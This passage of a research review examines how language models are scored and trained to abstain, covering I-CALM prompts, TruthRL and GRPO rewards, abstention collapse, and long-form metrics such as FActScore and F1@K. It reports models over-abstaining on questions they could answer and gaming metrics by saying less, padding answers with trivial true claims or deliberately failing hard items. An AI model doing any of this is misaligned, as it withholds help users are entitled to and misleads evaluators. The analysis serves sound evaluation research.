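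The net scores complicate the case for I-CALM. At L = 1, GPT-5 mini scored almost the same with either prompt, because the extra answers it gave under I-CALM were right only about half the time. Under the payoffs stated in the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini earned about 45 points per 100 questions with the simple instruction and 34 with I-CALM, while a program that always abstains would earn 40. None of the three models reached the required 70% selective accuracy under I-CALM, so all three would have earned more by never answering. Kalai and colleagues found the same failure.

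Zong and colleagues judge the prompts mainly by another measure, the share of errors caught plus the share of right answers kept, minus one. It equals 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for random ones, so withholding answers at random gains nothing. By this measure, I-CALM beat a threshold on stated confidence by an average of 28.7% at the same coverage, but results varied widely across models. I-CALM was 78% better on Llama, 16% better on Gemini, and 8% worse on GPT-5 mini.

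The measure also has a version of the manager's problem. It rises on average when a model declines any question on which its chance of being right is below its accuracy over all questions, including forced guesses. A model that would be right 90% of the time if it answered everything can therefore raise its score by declining a question it has an 85% chance of getting right, although that question is well worth attempting at L = 1. For Llama, which was right on less than a third of the questions, this threshold is too low at L = 1. The two separate shares are more informative than their sum, and someone who knows L can calculate a net score from the same data.

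### A penalty of 100 points

Zong and colleagues also changed the payoffs by large amounts, which clearly tests whether GPT-5 mini was calculating. The minimum confidence in the table follows from the payoffs.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Minimum confidence to answer | Errors caught | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
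| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% |

GPT-5 mini caught slightly fewer of its errors when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points than when it was 1 point, even though the confidence needed to make answering worthwhile rose from 70% to 99.4%. It responded much more to the reward for abstaining, but it still gave two-thirds of its right answers when abstaining earned 40 times as much as a right answer.

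Moon's models hardly responded to a larger reward for abstaining, but Moon varied the credit only between 0.5 and 0.99. Moon suggests that offering any reward matters more than its size. Zong and colleagues' extreme case shows that size can matter too, though it took a reward 100 times larger.

The other parts of the I-CALM prompt had a clearer effect. When the researchers stopped asking GPT-5 mini to state its confidence, its coverage fell from 56% to 25% and it became worse at choosing which questions to decline. Asking for its confidence seems to prevent some needless refusals, perhaps because the model then has to consider each question separately. Removing the payoffs instead raised coverage to 76% and increased the share of its answers that were wrong from 36% to 43%.

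### When nobody states a threshold

People who ask a chatbot for a fact seldom say how sure it should be. Without a stated scoring rule, the 12 small models Moon tested declined an average of 4% of the questions, and the three models Zong and colleagues tested declined between 0.1% and 4%. Some models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, decline far more often without any instruction. Tests with an open rubric can show how a model behaves when someone states the penalty for an error, but when a user asks a question without one, the model applies whatever confidence threshold it acquired in training.

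A company that deploys a model can write a threshold into the prompt for every conversation. For small models, Moon's evidence suggests it is better to apply the threshold outside the model, if the company has a set of graded answers to questions like those its users ask. In one test with OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, adjusting the probabilities with 100 graded questions gave a net score of −4 per 100. The score rose to 2 with 200 questions and to about 4 with all 2,540.

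## Training models with a reward for abstaining

A developer can also try to set the threshold for answering while training the model. The usual method is reinforcement learning on graded answers. The model responds to each question several times, a program grades each response and assigns it a reward, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-reward ones more likely. When the model learns to abstain depends on how the reward for abstaining compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers.

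### What an abstention earns

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from SimpleQA's) compares two rewards for short factual answers. The binary reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Its break-even probability is zero, as with plain accuracy. The three-way reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the net score with L = 1, and its break-even probability is 50%.

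A developer could instead reward a batch of responses by its selective accuracy, which averages over the attempts alone. That reward gives no credit for coverage, so the incentive to decline tasks would grow as training went on. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, training would first discourage the 40 harder ones. That would raise the system's average from 85% to 95%, so training would then discourage every task with less than a 95% chance of success. The threshold would keep rising, whereas with the three-way reward it stays at 50%.

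### A group of eight answers

TruthRL uses an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The table shows these scores for groups of eight, with L = 1 except in the fourth row.

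| Group | Each right answer | Each wrong answer | Each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| 1 wrong, 7 abstentions | – | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 1 wrong, 7 abstentions, L = 9 | – | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 1 right, 7 abstentions | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| 8 abstentions | – | – | 0 |

The rewards in the top row add up to −4, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. An abstention is half a point above average, so training encourages it. In the next row, the model usually gets the question right, so an abstention is half a point below average and training discourages it. The binary reward would treat the abstentions in both groups as wrong answers.

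When all eight responses are abstentions, every reward is zero and so is every difference from the average, so the model learns nothing from the question, even if it would have answered correctly every time. It also learns nothing from eight wrong answers, but if it keeps guessing, it will sometimes guess right. Once it has stopped answering, the algorithm has no answers to compare with its abstentions.

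Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that when a group contains a single answer, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the penalty, L. A wrong answer counts −2.65 whether L is 1 or 9, and a right answer counts +2.65. Training therefore encourages answering whenever the chance of success is above 50%, although at L = 9 the threshold should be 90%.

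*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which all eight responses in a group are answers. A right answer earns one point more than a wrong one whatever the penalty, so a higher penalty lowers all eight rewards equally and doesn't change how the responses compare. The penalty has a direct effect only in groups that mix answers with abstentions.

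### What TruthRL gained and lost

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. In one setting the models also received retrieved documents. The table shows results per 100 questions, averaged across the four sets. Coverage and selective accuracy are calculated from the published results.

| Model and setting | Reward | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Net score (L = 1) |
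|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, documents | Binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 99.9% | 52.3% | 4.5 |
| Llama, documents | Three-way | 44.4 | 18.8 | 63.2% | 70.3% | 25.6 |
| Qwen, documents | Binary | 47.9 | 50.1 | 98.0% | 48.9% | −2.3 |
| Qwen, documents | Three-way | 37.6 | 14.6 | 52.2% | 72.0% | 23.1 |
| Llama, memory only | Binary | 36.7 | 63.3 | 100% | 36.7% | −26.7 |
| Llama, memory only | Three-way | 31.0 | 20.5 | 51.5% | 60.2% | 10.5 |
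| Qwen, memory only | Binary | 28.6 | 70.6 | 99.2% | 28.8% | −42.0 |
| Qwen, memory only | Three-way | 18.6 | 12.9 | 31.5% | 59.0% | 5.7 |

Models trained with the three-way reward gave 6 to 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions than those trained with the binary reward, but also 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. Qwen without documents lost more than a third of its right answers. The extra answers given under the binary reward were right only 12% to 22% of the time, well below the 50% needed to break even at L = 1, so the abstentions were worthwhile as a group at that value of L. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found about the questions TruthRL declines.

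The averages obscure one weak result, on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets. The net score there was slightly negative for both models in both settings, so a program that declined everything would have scored higher.

Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining. These results are for Llama on CRAG with documents, and the number of right answers is calculated from the other two numbers.

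| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 led the model to decline about ten more questions per 100. It lost six right answers to avoid fewer than four wrong ones, so about 63% of the lost answers were right. That is over-abstention at L = 1, where the threshold for answering is 50%, but it is consistent with the new reward, which raises the threshold to 75%.

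Training a model to abstain can make it decline most of the tasks it could otherwise do. Wei and colleagues trained Llama on factual questions with R-Tuning, an older method, and it then declined 91% of the grade-school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. It got 2.4% of the problems right, compared with 83.0% without this training. Llama trained with TruthRL got 84.6% right and declined 2.7%.

### How a model stops answering

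Che and colleagues show that a reward of the same kind can train a model to abstain on questions it could answer. In their analysis, this requires three conditions at once. Answering everything must lose points on average. The questions must share the parameters that control whether the model answers, so that discouraging an answer to a hard question also discourages answers to easy ones. The model must also choose between answering and abstaining during training.

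Suppose half the questions have a 95% chance of success, the other half have a 10% chance, and L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 3. Answering an easy question gains 0.8 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 2.6. The best policy is to answer only the easy half. But if training at first can only raise or lower the model's overall tendency to answer, it will lower that tendency, because the average loss on hard questions is larger than the average gain on easy ones.

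The model could still recover by learning to tell the two halves apart, but the training signal weakens as it answers less often. If P is the probability of answering, each update is proportional to P(1 − P). That factor is 0.25 when P is 50%, about 0.01 when P is 1%, and 0.0001 when P is 0.01%. In the last case, the model answers only one time in ten thousand, so it almost never produces a right answer for training to reward.

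Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that the standard version of this penalty shrinks by the same factor as the reward signal, so its pull back toward answering also fades. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number toward zero, which looks like progress on a developer's chart.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mix of TriviaQA and PopQA questions in which answering everything would lose points. The model began each response by choosing between a token for answering and one for refusing. On 500 held-out questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to 0.8% or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

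A control run suggests that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed only that signal, the median probability of answering the easier questions stayed at 100%. GRPO's cancellation of the penalty can't explain the collapse, because the algorithm in these runs did not divide by the standard deviation.

A single run with the 7B version of the model also collapsed within ten steps. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then recovered somewhere between steps 6,300 and 7,900. By the end the median was back at 100%, but the average over the 500 questions was only 65%. Stopping training at step 5,000 would have produced a model that declined nearly everything.

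Che and colleagues give two reasons why TruthRL avoided the collapse. Its penalty was 1, so the cancellation made no difference, and its questions were probably easy enough that answering everything didn't lose points. The second reason fits the setting with documents, where the untrained Llama got 48.8% of CRAG right and 43.5% wrong. It is less convincing for Qwen without documents, which started at a net score of −17 on CRAG and still answered a third of the questions after training, unless the training questions were easier than the test questions. The collapse is a real risk, but the evidence for it comes from one family of models and a question mix built to cause it. The models also refused with a special token, and nobody has yet shown the collapse with refusals in ordinary sentences.

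### Training confidence and leaving out the choice

The same paper's remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 2 points plus a Brier score of 1 − (1 − c)², while a wrong answer earns only a Brier score of 1 − c². The Brier score is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. A separate program then applies the threshold when the model is in use.

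The points for a right answer are essential because the Brier score alone rewards a model for deliberately failing hard questions and reporting 0% confidence, much as selective accuracy rewards it for skipping them. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries and reports 30% confidence, its Brier score averages 0.79. If it deliberately answers wrong and reports 0%, it scores a perfect 1. With 2 points added for a right answer, the honest attempt averages 1.39 and the deliberate failure still earns 1.

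In three runs on the small model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The coverage figure is for the easier questions, of which the model could answer more than 90% correctly, so it still missed many right answers by declining about a fifth of them. Che and colleagues attribute this to the simple linear readout they used to extract confidence from the model's internal state. The 7B model did much better in its one run, with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

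### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, kept abstention in training and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. They had first told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points, but the models hardly ever abstained. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty, using difficult problems from the MATH benchmark. The table shows results per 100 problems for three of these copies. Some of the counts of right answers and all the net scores are calculated from the published figures.

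| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Net score at L = 1 | Net score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | 88.6% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 93.3% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 95.8% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 had little downside, since the model lost one right answer and avoided five wrong ones. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 avoided another 3.5 wrong answers but lost 25 right ones, which is worthwhile only if one wrong answer outweighs more than seven right ones. Selective accuracy is highest for the most cautious model, regardless of how much harm an error does.

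A company that serves users with different needs would rather have one model that adapts. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model by drawing the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained on a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the adaptive one. The adaptive model seems to have mostly learned the average penalty and ignored the stated one, a failure similar to that of Moon's fine-tuned OLMo 3.

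Training was less stable on Knights & Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 10, Qwen3-1.7B declined 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, then recovered and declined only 10% of them by step 300. With a penalty of 20 it ended up declining everything. Che and colleagues' first condition roughly predicts this. The version trained without a penalty got 84% of the puzzles right and 16% wrong, so answering everything gains a little at L = 5 but loses about 0.8 points per puzzle at L = 10 and 2.4 at L = 20. (The match is only rough because the models were weaker early in training.)

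Given more tries, the model trained with a penalty of 1 could also solve most of the puzzles it had declined. It first got 77.5% right and declined 19.5%. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again after each abstention, up to 64 times, it got 92.5% right and declined only 0.5%. About four-fifths of the additional answers were right, far above the 50% break-even probability. This doesn't quite prove over-abstention, because each new try let the model reason afresh, and forced guesses on the first try might have been right less often.

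### A selector outside the model

Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches. They tried four versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, with three runs of each, using 504 TriviaQA questions. For the outside approach, they left the model unchanged and used a separate component to determine which answers to release. The simpler of the two components they tried was a filter that worked like Moon's outside threshold, with its probabilities adjusted on 500 graded questions. The other was a selector, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to recognize correct ones.

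They tested everything at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which had been used in the reinforcement learning. The table shows results on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, averaged across the two thresholds. The last column gives points per 100 questions, where a right answer earns 1 minus the threshold and a wrong answer loses the threshold.

| Method | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right answers per 100 questions | Score |
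|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 57.1% | 45.3 | −14.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 27.6% | 77.9% | 21.5 | 0.9 |
| Adjusted filter | 20.2% | 77.0% | 15.6 | 2.4 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 85.5% | 26.4 | 4.2 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector released more answers than the filter, with fewer errors among them. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the filter released two answers out of 2,000 and the selector released 21%, of which 89% were right. The same filter without the adjustment released about 46 right answers per 100 questions, so the selector still withheld at least 19 right answers that the model had produced. At such high thresholds, the selector has to withhold some right answers to avoid errors.

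Three of the four versions of reinforcement learning scored below zero on average, and none of the changes between versions helped in every run. This is weak evidence against training the model itself to decide when to abstain, because the selector learned from four times as many questions and Wei and colleagues got much better results with a different setup. The selector's three runs took under two hours in total, compared with nearly 24 for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs, but the selector adds a scoring step to every answer.

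Every method scored below zero on NQ-Open, a second set of questions that Terven and colleagues had not used for training or adjustment. The selector answered 9.5% of the questions and got 57% of those right. Strict grading may partly explain the low scores, because a partial human review found correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, but the review did not raise the selector's score above zero.

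### Where to put the threshold

For most developers, a threshold applied outside the model is a better starting point than training the model to abstain. The model still answers every question, so the developer can see how many right answers each threshold withholds and can adjust it when the harm from an error changes. When a model is trained to abstain, the developer can't see the answer it would have given, and changing the penalty has so far required training another model.

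The outside approach depends on a confidence score that stays accurate when the questions change, and the NQ-Open result and Moon's transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA both show how easily a score can lose that accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues also report that their separately trained models beat a threshold on stated confidence whenever errors carried a penalty, most clearly when the penalty was high. Training a model to decide when to abstain is therefore reasonable when the penalty is known in advance and unlikely to change, a program can grade the answers, and the training questions resemble the ones users will ask.

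A developer who uses that approach should track coverage on questions the model is known to answer correctly, and force it to answer some of the questions it declines. The average reward can't replace these checks while it is still below zero, because a rise from −0.5 to −0.01 can mean either that the model is learning which questions to decline or that it has nearly stopped answering.

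## Long answers scored by the share of true claims

In the tests so far, a model answers or declines each question separately. A biography or an explanation contains dozens of claims, and the model can decline any of them by leaving it out. These abstentions are invisible because the answer doesn't mark omitted claims with "I don't know". The number of claims also depends on the model's answer, so there is no fixed total to divide by. An evaluator can still calculate factual precision, the share of the claims that are true, which is selective accuracy with each claim counted as an attempt. Determining how many claims the answer should have contained is much harder.

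### Biographies split into facts

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Other annotators checked every fact against Wikipedia. A biography's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over its biographies. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each fact.

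If a model refuses to write a biography, FActScore leaves that person out of the average. The table shows the three systems whose biographies people checked by hand. The last column, calculated from the published shares, counts each refusal as a zero.

| System | Biographies written | Facts per biography | FActScore | Refusals counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 42.3% |
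| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 64.9% |

About half of ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT comes from excluding refusals from the score. Some of those refusals may have been wise. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. If a false claim does as much harm as a true claim does good, a biography with only 16% of its claims true does more harm than good.

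A model can also raise its score by writing less. Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones, so stopping early improves the score even when most of the omitted facts would have been true. They acknowledge that abstaining or stating fewer facts may raise the score, and recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts beside it.

The number of facts matters a lot when comparing GPT-4 with ChatGPT. *OpenFActScore* (Fonseca Lage and Ostermann, 2025) reproduces scores that give them nearly the same precision, 73.1% for GPT-4 and 71.6% for ChatGPT. But GPT-4 stated 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37, so GPT-4 gave roughly 44 true and 16 false facts, and ChatGPT 26 true and 11 false. With L = 1, the net score per biography is about 28 for GPT-4 and about 16 for ChatGPT.

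These net scores depend heavily on the checker. When Fonseca Lage and Ostermann rescored ten models with open-source checkers, the ranking stayed the same but GPT-4's precision fell to 50%. At that precision, its net score would be zero.

The FActScore software also has a length penalty, which by default lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. ChatGPT averaged more than four facts per sentence, so ten facts is only two or three sentences. The penalty lowers the score of a model that gives a single safe fact, but not the score of one that gives ten safe facts instead of forty.

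### A target number of facts

The usual remedy is to add a measure of how much the answer covers. Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed one called F1@K in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They also introduced LongFact, a set of prompts that call for answers of several paragraphs, and SAFE, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks them with web searches.

F1@K assumes that a full answer contains K true claims. If an answer makes T claims and S of them are true, its precision is S/T and its recall is S/K, capped at 100%. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, like the F-score for short questions.

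Suppose one answer makes ten claims, all true, and another makes forty claims, of which 36 are true.

| Answer | Precision | F1@10 | F1@64 | F1@178 | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, 10 true | 100% | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 40 claims, 36 true | 90% | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 32 |

The short answer has higher precision, but the long one scores higher on both F1@64 and the net score. The long answer adds 26 true claims and four false ones, so it is better unless a false claim does more than 6.5 times as much harm as a true claim does good.

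LongFact results show a similar reversal. As *HalluLens* (2025) summarizes them, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%. Those two figures imply about 39 true claims in a typical answer. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, at 95.0%.

### What F1@K pays for one more claim

While an answer has fewer than K true claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(K + T)

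This is SimpleQA's F-score with K in place of the number of questions, so the same rule applies. Another claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is above half the current score. That threshold is about 14% for the ten-claim answer and 35% for the forty-claim answer, so at L = 1 adding a claim that is probably false can raise the expected score of either answer.

The incentive reverses once the answer reaches K true claims. Recall can't rise any further, so another claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. If K = 64 and an answer has 70 claims, 63 of them true, the next claim needs a 47% chance of being true to raise the expected score. If it is true, the one after that needs about 90%. F1@K therefore encourages guessing up to the target and caution beyond it, regardless of how much harm a false claim does.

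K therefore matters, and nobody has a good way to choose it. In the example, the short answer scores higher if K is 11 or less. One common choice for K is the median number of claims that a group of models makes. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried this with several groups and got values from 5 to 29 for biographies. One model's answers scored 0.44 at K = 5, and the same answers scored 0.33 at K = 29. The six models they compared on biographies ranked the same at both values, so an arbitrary K may be tolerable for ranking models that write answers of similar length. But a small gain that was statistically significant at K = 20 was not significant at K = 23.

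*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of true claims instead. This is sensible because a reader who has both precision and the number of claims can apply any penalty.

### Padding with safe facts

Recall counts every true claim equally, whether or not it is useful to the reader. If the ten-claim answer adds 26 true but trivial statements, its F1@64 rises to 0.72, above the more informative answer's 0.69. Its net score rises to 36, also above that answer's. Trivial statements can also inflate precision. Adding 26 true ones to a ten-claim answer with five errors would raise its precision from 50% to 86%.

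A model taking SimpleQA can skip hard questions but can't add easy ones, whereas a model writing a biography can leave out hard facts and add easy ones. An obvious fact is nearly always more likely to be true than the answer's average claim, so adding one raises the share of true claims.

Amatya and colleagues found many such facts when they scored long answers with VeriScore, a program that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and searches the web for support. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. VeriScore accepted claims from that explanation, including that garden designers consider the climate. Another answer earned credit twice for calling the same person a community leader.

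About two-fifths of the long answers contained true claims that didn't address the prompt. When the researchers had a language model remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a set of general factual prompts called Alpaca-Fact. These figures probably overestimate the drop, because two of the researchers checked a sample of the removals and agreed with only 55% of them.

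FActScore's human annotators had handled this better. They marked irrelevant facts separately, and the published shares show that those facts counted against the score.

### Rewarding precision alone

With long answers, researchers can test fairly directly whether optimizing a ratio makes a model say less, by counting its claims before and after training. Chen and colleagues ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B with six sets of prompts.

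They first generated ten answers to each training prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest precision. The model's precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of true claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. This drop is expected, since the most precise of ten answers will often be a short one. However, the same examples also taught the model to reason at length before answering, so the selection for precision may not be the only cause of these changes.

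They then used reinforcement learning. Their basic reward is the number of true claims divided by one more than the number of all claims, S/(T + 1). To this they could add two other terms:

- The detail term is a weight times the logarithm of 1 + S. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 true claims to 20 earns about as much as going from 50 to 100.
- The relevance term is a bonus of 0.1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model.

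The table gives averages over the six sets of prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. The net score is calculated from the published counts.

| Reward | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Net score (L = 1) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 1.4 | 50.0% |
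| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 19.9 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 27.8 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 18.2 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 20.0 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 27.2 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, the model made about five fewer claims per answer, but more of them were true than before. By this count, it didn't over-abstain. However, GPT-4o preferred its answers less often than the original ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the facts were irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

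The introduction to their paper, however, says that a model rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. A likely reason for the difference is the 1 in the denominator of the reward in the table. The researchers added it to avoid dividing by zero, but, as Amatya and colleagues point out, it also rewards making more claims. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim earns 0.5, one with ten earns 0.91 and one with fifty earns 0.98, whereas plain precision gives all three a score of 1.

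The model's weak starting point probably helped too. Under this reward, another claim is worth adding if its chance of being true is above S/(T + 1). This threshold was about 50% for the original model's average answer, the same as the break-even probability at L = 1. It rose to about 73% by the end of training, so a stronger model would have had more reason to leave out worthwhile claims.

The net score would not have revealed the padding, because the model rewarded for precision and detail has the highest net score but the lowest win rate. Replacing a ratio with a net score removes the incentive to shrink the denominator, but someone still has to decide which successes are worth counting. Chen and colleagues chose to reward precision and relevance in their main model, which made 23% more true claims than the original model and was the most preferred. All the results in the table come from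 automatic judges, and the researchers did not have people check the answers.

### An attempt to reproduce the results

Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for making models more factual, including Chen and colleagues'. On a common set of tests, none of the methods substantially improved on the original model. They trained their version of Chen and colleagues' method for only about a tenth of the original steps, so their result can't refute the published gains.

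Models can lose true claims during fine-tuning, before they are rewarded for precision. After fine-tuning on Chen and colleagues' released examples, the model's true claims fell from 12.0 to 10.3 per biography, while its precision hardly changed. Reinforcement learning then had little effect on either figure. With FLAME, a 2024 method that trains a model to prefer answers with higher precision, true claims fell to 10.3 during fine-tuning and were at 10.6 after the preference training. The models therefore seem to have learned to give shorter answers from the fine-tuning examples rather than from the reward for precision.

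The most extreme case was a method called FAITH, which fine-tuned the model on short answers to trivia questions. Afterward, the model's average biography shrank from 274 words to three. It had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4% against 35.1% for the original model, but it made only 0.4 true claims per answer, and its F1@20 fell from 0.37 to 0.04.

The comparison is less clear under the net score. The original model made 12.0 true claims per biography and 15.6 unsupported ones, for a net score of −3.6 at L = 1, so the three-word biographies scored higher. On Alpaca-Fact, the original model scored about 10 and FAITH about 0.1. But "unsupported" only means that the program found no evidence for a claim. In a sample that two of the researchers labeled by hand, the program was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held for the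 original model's biographies, its net score would be about 7. Such mistakes affect F1@K less, because it doesn't subtract anything for a rejected claim.

The reproduction also includes a case with short questions. KnowRL, whose reward gives partial credit for abstaining, had reported a rise in SimpleQA accuracy from 1.9% to 4.6%, with refusals left out of the calculation. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 questions and found a similar rise, from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the model now declined 93% of the questions instead of 10%, and its right answers fell from nine to two. Although declining that often was reasonable at L = 1 for a model that was nearly always wrong, the higher accuracy did not reflect a gain in knowledge.

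### Rewards that count what is missing

If scoring precision alone can lead a model to produce too little information, adding recall should help, and some evidence suggests it does. FactAlign, another 2024 method in the reproduction, trains a model to produce answers with a high F1@100. Its released model made about as many claims as before training, but 6% more true ones and 19% fewer unsupported ones. Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model by the same method, but without the general-purpose data in the original recipe. Its answers became denser with claims, unsupported claims grew fastest, and its F1@100 fell.

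*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compares two rewards for customer-support agents, one for precision alone and one for precision and coverage combined. It measures coverage against the verified claims in a human operator's reply to the same customer, rather than against an arbitrary K. The combined reward led the agent to give a text answer more often and to match the customer's intent better, but also to hallucinate more. The lower answer rate under precision alone fits the worry about precision better than Chen and colleagues' table does.

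The same project capped precision at 0.6 for replies with no factual claims, such as a question to the customer. Without a cap, an agent might have earned full marks by asking for clarification every time.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also prepares a checklist of facts for each question and adds a penalty for overlong answers. A checklist is harder to game than a count of true claims because trivial facts won't be on it, but someone has to compile one for every training question.

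Another approach trains the model to choose among its claims. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, start from a model's written reasoning and score each step by the share of its claims that web searches support. They label each step reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. The model then learns to produce the labels and the shorter answer. In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, the average factuality score rose from 68% to 80%.

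The table compares this with training the model to answer or abstain on the whole question, and with reinforcement learning that uses VeriScore as the reward. The figures are F1@K in percent, averaged over five sets of prompts.

| Model | Original | Answer or abstain | Reinforcement learning | Choosing claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
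| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

Abstaining on whole questions did badly, partly because F1@K gives a refusal zero, the same score as an answer in which every claim is false. Some of those refusals may have been right if false claims were penalized heavily enough. But refusing a whole question also discards the claims the model was sure of, which a model that can drop single claims could keep. Luo and colleagues note that their cutoff for a reliable step is close to the best rule when false claims and omissions are penalized differently. This applies Chow's argument to parts of an answer.

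## Code suggestions scored by how often they are accepted

When a programmer pauses while typing, a code completion tool in the editor can show a suggestion in gray text at the cursor or show nothing, so each pause is a task the tool can attempt or decline. The programmer grades each suggestion by pressing the tab key to accept it or typing on to reject it. Acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown, is therefore a measure of selective accuracy. A tool can raise it by showing only the completions that the programmer is nearly certain to want.

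An unwanted suggestion usually distracts the programmer for only a moment. The break-even probability is therefore low, and a tool can be useful even if programmers reject most of what it shows. Nearly all the published figures come from companies reporting on their own tools.

### Why developers adopted acceptance rate

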